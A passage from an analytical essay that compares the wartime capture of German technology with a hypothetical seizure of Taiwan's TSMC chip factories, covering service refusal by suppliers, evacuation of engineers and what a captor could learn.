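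The warning is plausible, but Chinese engineers are already dismantling ASML parts in Shenzhen, so the service contracts don't protect all of the technology. The warning would also be less persuasive after an invasion. Foreign suppliers could keep servicing a seized factory to discourage its new owner from opening the machines, but then they would be helping it produce advanced chips. AppleInsider's *If China invades Taiwan, TSMC can wreck Apple's chip production line remotely* reports a way to stop production sooner, but this too would leave most of the hardware available for study.

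### Evacuating the engineers

Taiwan or its allies could instead try to evacuate the most important engineers. This would deny an invader the people most able to keep the machines running without outside help. It would also let other countries use the engineers' skills, provided there were factories for them to work in. The Zeiss evacuees had little to do in Heidenheim until the Americans let them start a new company in 1946. TSMC's engineers would have somewhere to work, since the company already has a working plant in Arizona with many Taiwanese staff and is building more plants.

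The number of people would make an evacuation very difficult. TSMC has about 72,000 employees in Taiwan, and they would want to bring their families. The Americans evacuated only about 5,500 people from Thuringia and Saxony, relatives included, and did so after the fighting had ended. Evacuating people from an island under attack would be far more dangerous and might save only a small part of the staff.

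A small evacuation could still slow a captured chip factory down, but its effect may be limited. Jena replaced much of its lost leadership from the staff who had stayed, and a chip factory that kept most of its engineers might also train new leaders. It would have a harder time than Jena if foreign companies refused to supply it, so an evacuation would probably work best together with a refusal of service.

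Some engineers would not want to leave, like the chemists whom the Americans removed from Schkopau by force. Those who stayed might do no more than their new managers demanded, as many of the deported Germans did. In a process with a thousand steps, an engineer who was slow to report a fault could ruin many wafers, and the managers might struggle to prove that the delay was deliberate.

Planning an evacuation could also do harm before any war. The Council on Foreign Relations' worry about public trust applies here too, because anyone not on the list of people to rescue would know they were staying behind. Postings abroad are a less alarming way to spread skills, and TSMC already uses them. But each engineer it sends to Arizona is one fewer in Taiwan, where the government wants to keep the company's most advanced work.

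### What a skilled captor could learn

Over several years, China might gain more from studying the factories than from running them. Like the Soviet Union with jet engines by 1946, it already has an industry that makes a less advanced version of the product. Its largest chipmaker, SMIC, produces 7-nanometre chips without EUV by printing several patterns on the same layer with older machines. This method is expensive and causes more defects, but engineers who have used it would understand much of what they found at TSMC. Soviet engineers had a similar head start in copying the Nene because they had already worked on German jets.

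TSMC's process knowledge might be the easiest part of a captured factory to use. Chinese factories could apply some of its recipes and methods of finding defects to machines they already own, especially if TSMC's engineers helped. Copying the EUV machines would take much longer. Gilli and colleagues expect that access to a complete machine would speed up work on particular components, but that a company would still have to learn how to make them all work together. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told ASML that it suspected one of the machines had already reached China. *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the department has published no evidence and that ASML denies the claim.

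Taiwan's factories would offer a captor more than a single smuggled machine could, because they have many working machines, years of records and thousands of people who use the machines every day. Gilli and colleagues' argument therefore applies less strongly to them. But ASML and its suppliers in Europe, the United States and Japan hold most of the knowledge of how to build the machines, and an invasion of Taiwan would not reach them.

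### Where the German cases stop helping

A few hundred engineers could understand the whole V-2, although the Soviet Union needed a new industry to build it. No group that size understands everything in an advanced chip factory, where the EUV machine is only one of many kinds of equipment. A captor that copied that machine perfectly would still need the resist, the equipment to apply it and the instruments to find defects, each from a supplier with its own hard-won skills.

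German machines also kept working without their makers' help. A lathe from Jena could run for decades at Krasnogorsk if a local mechanic maintained it, and nobody in Germany could switch it off remotely or stop it by withholding software. The Soviets sometimes depended on German supplies, such as the calcium from Bitterfeld, but they controlled the town. An invader of Taiwan would not control the Netherlands or Japan, whose companies supply the island's chip factories.

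The most valuable German captures brought their benefits over decades, as Soviet, French and American engineers designed something better than what they had captured. Chips go out of date much faster, but demand for AI processors is so high that even a year or two of extra output could matter a great deal. An invader might therefore care most about the first months after suppliers cut off support, the period for which the German cases offer the least guidance.
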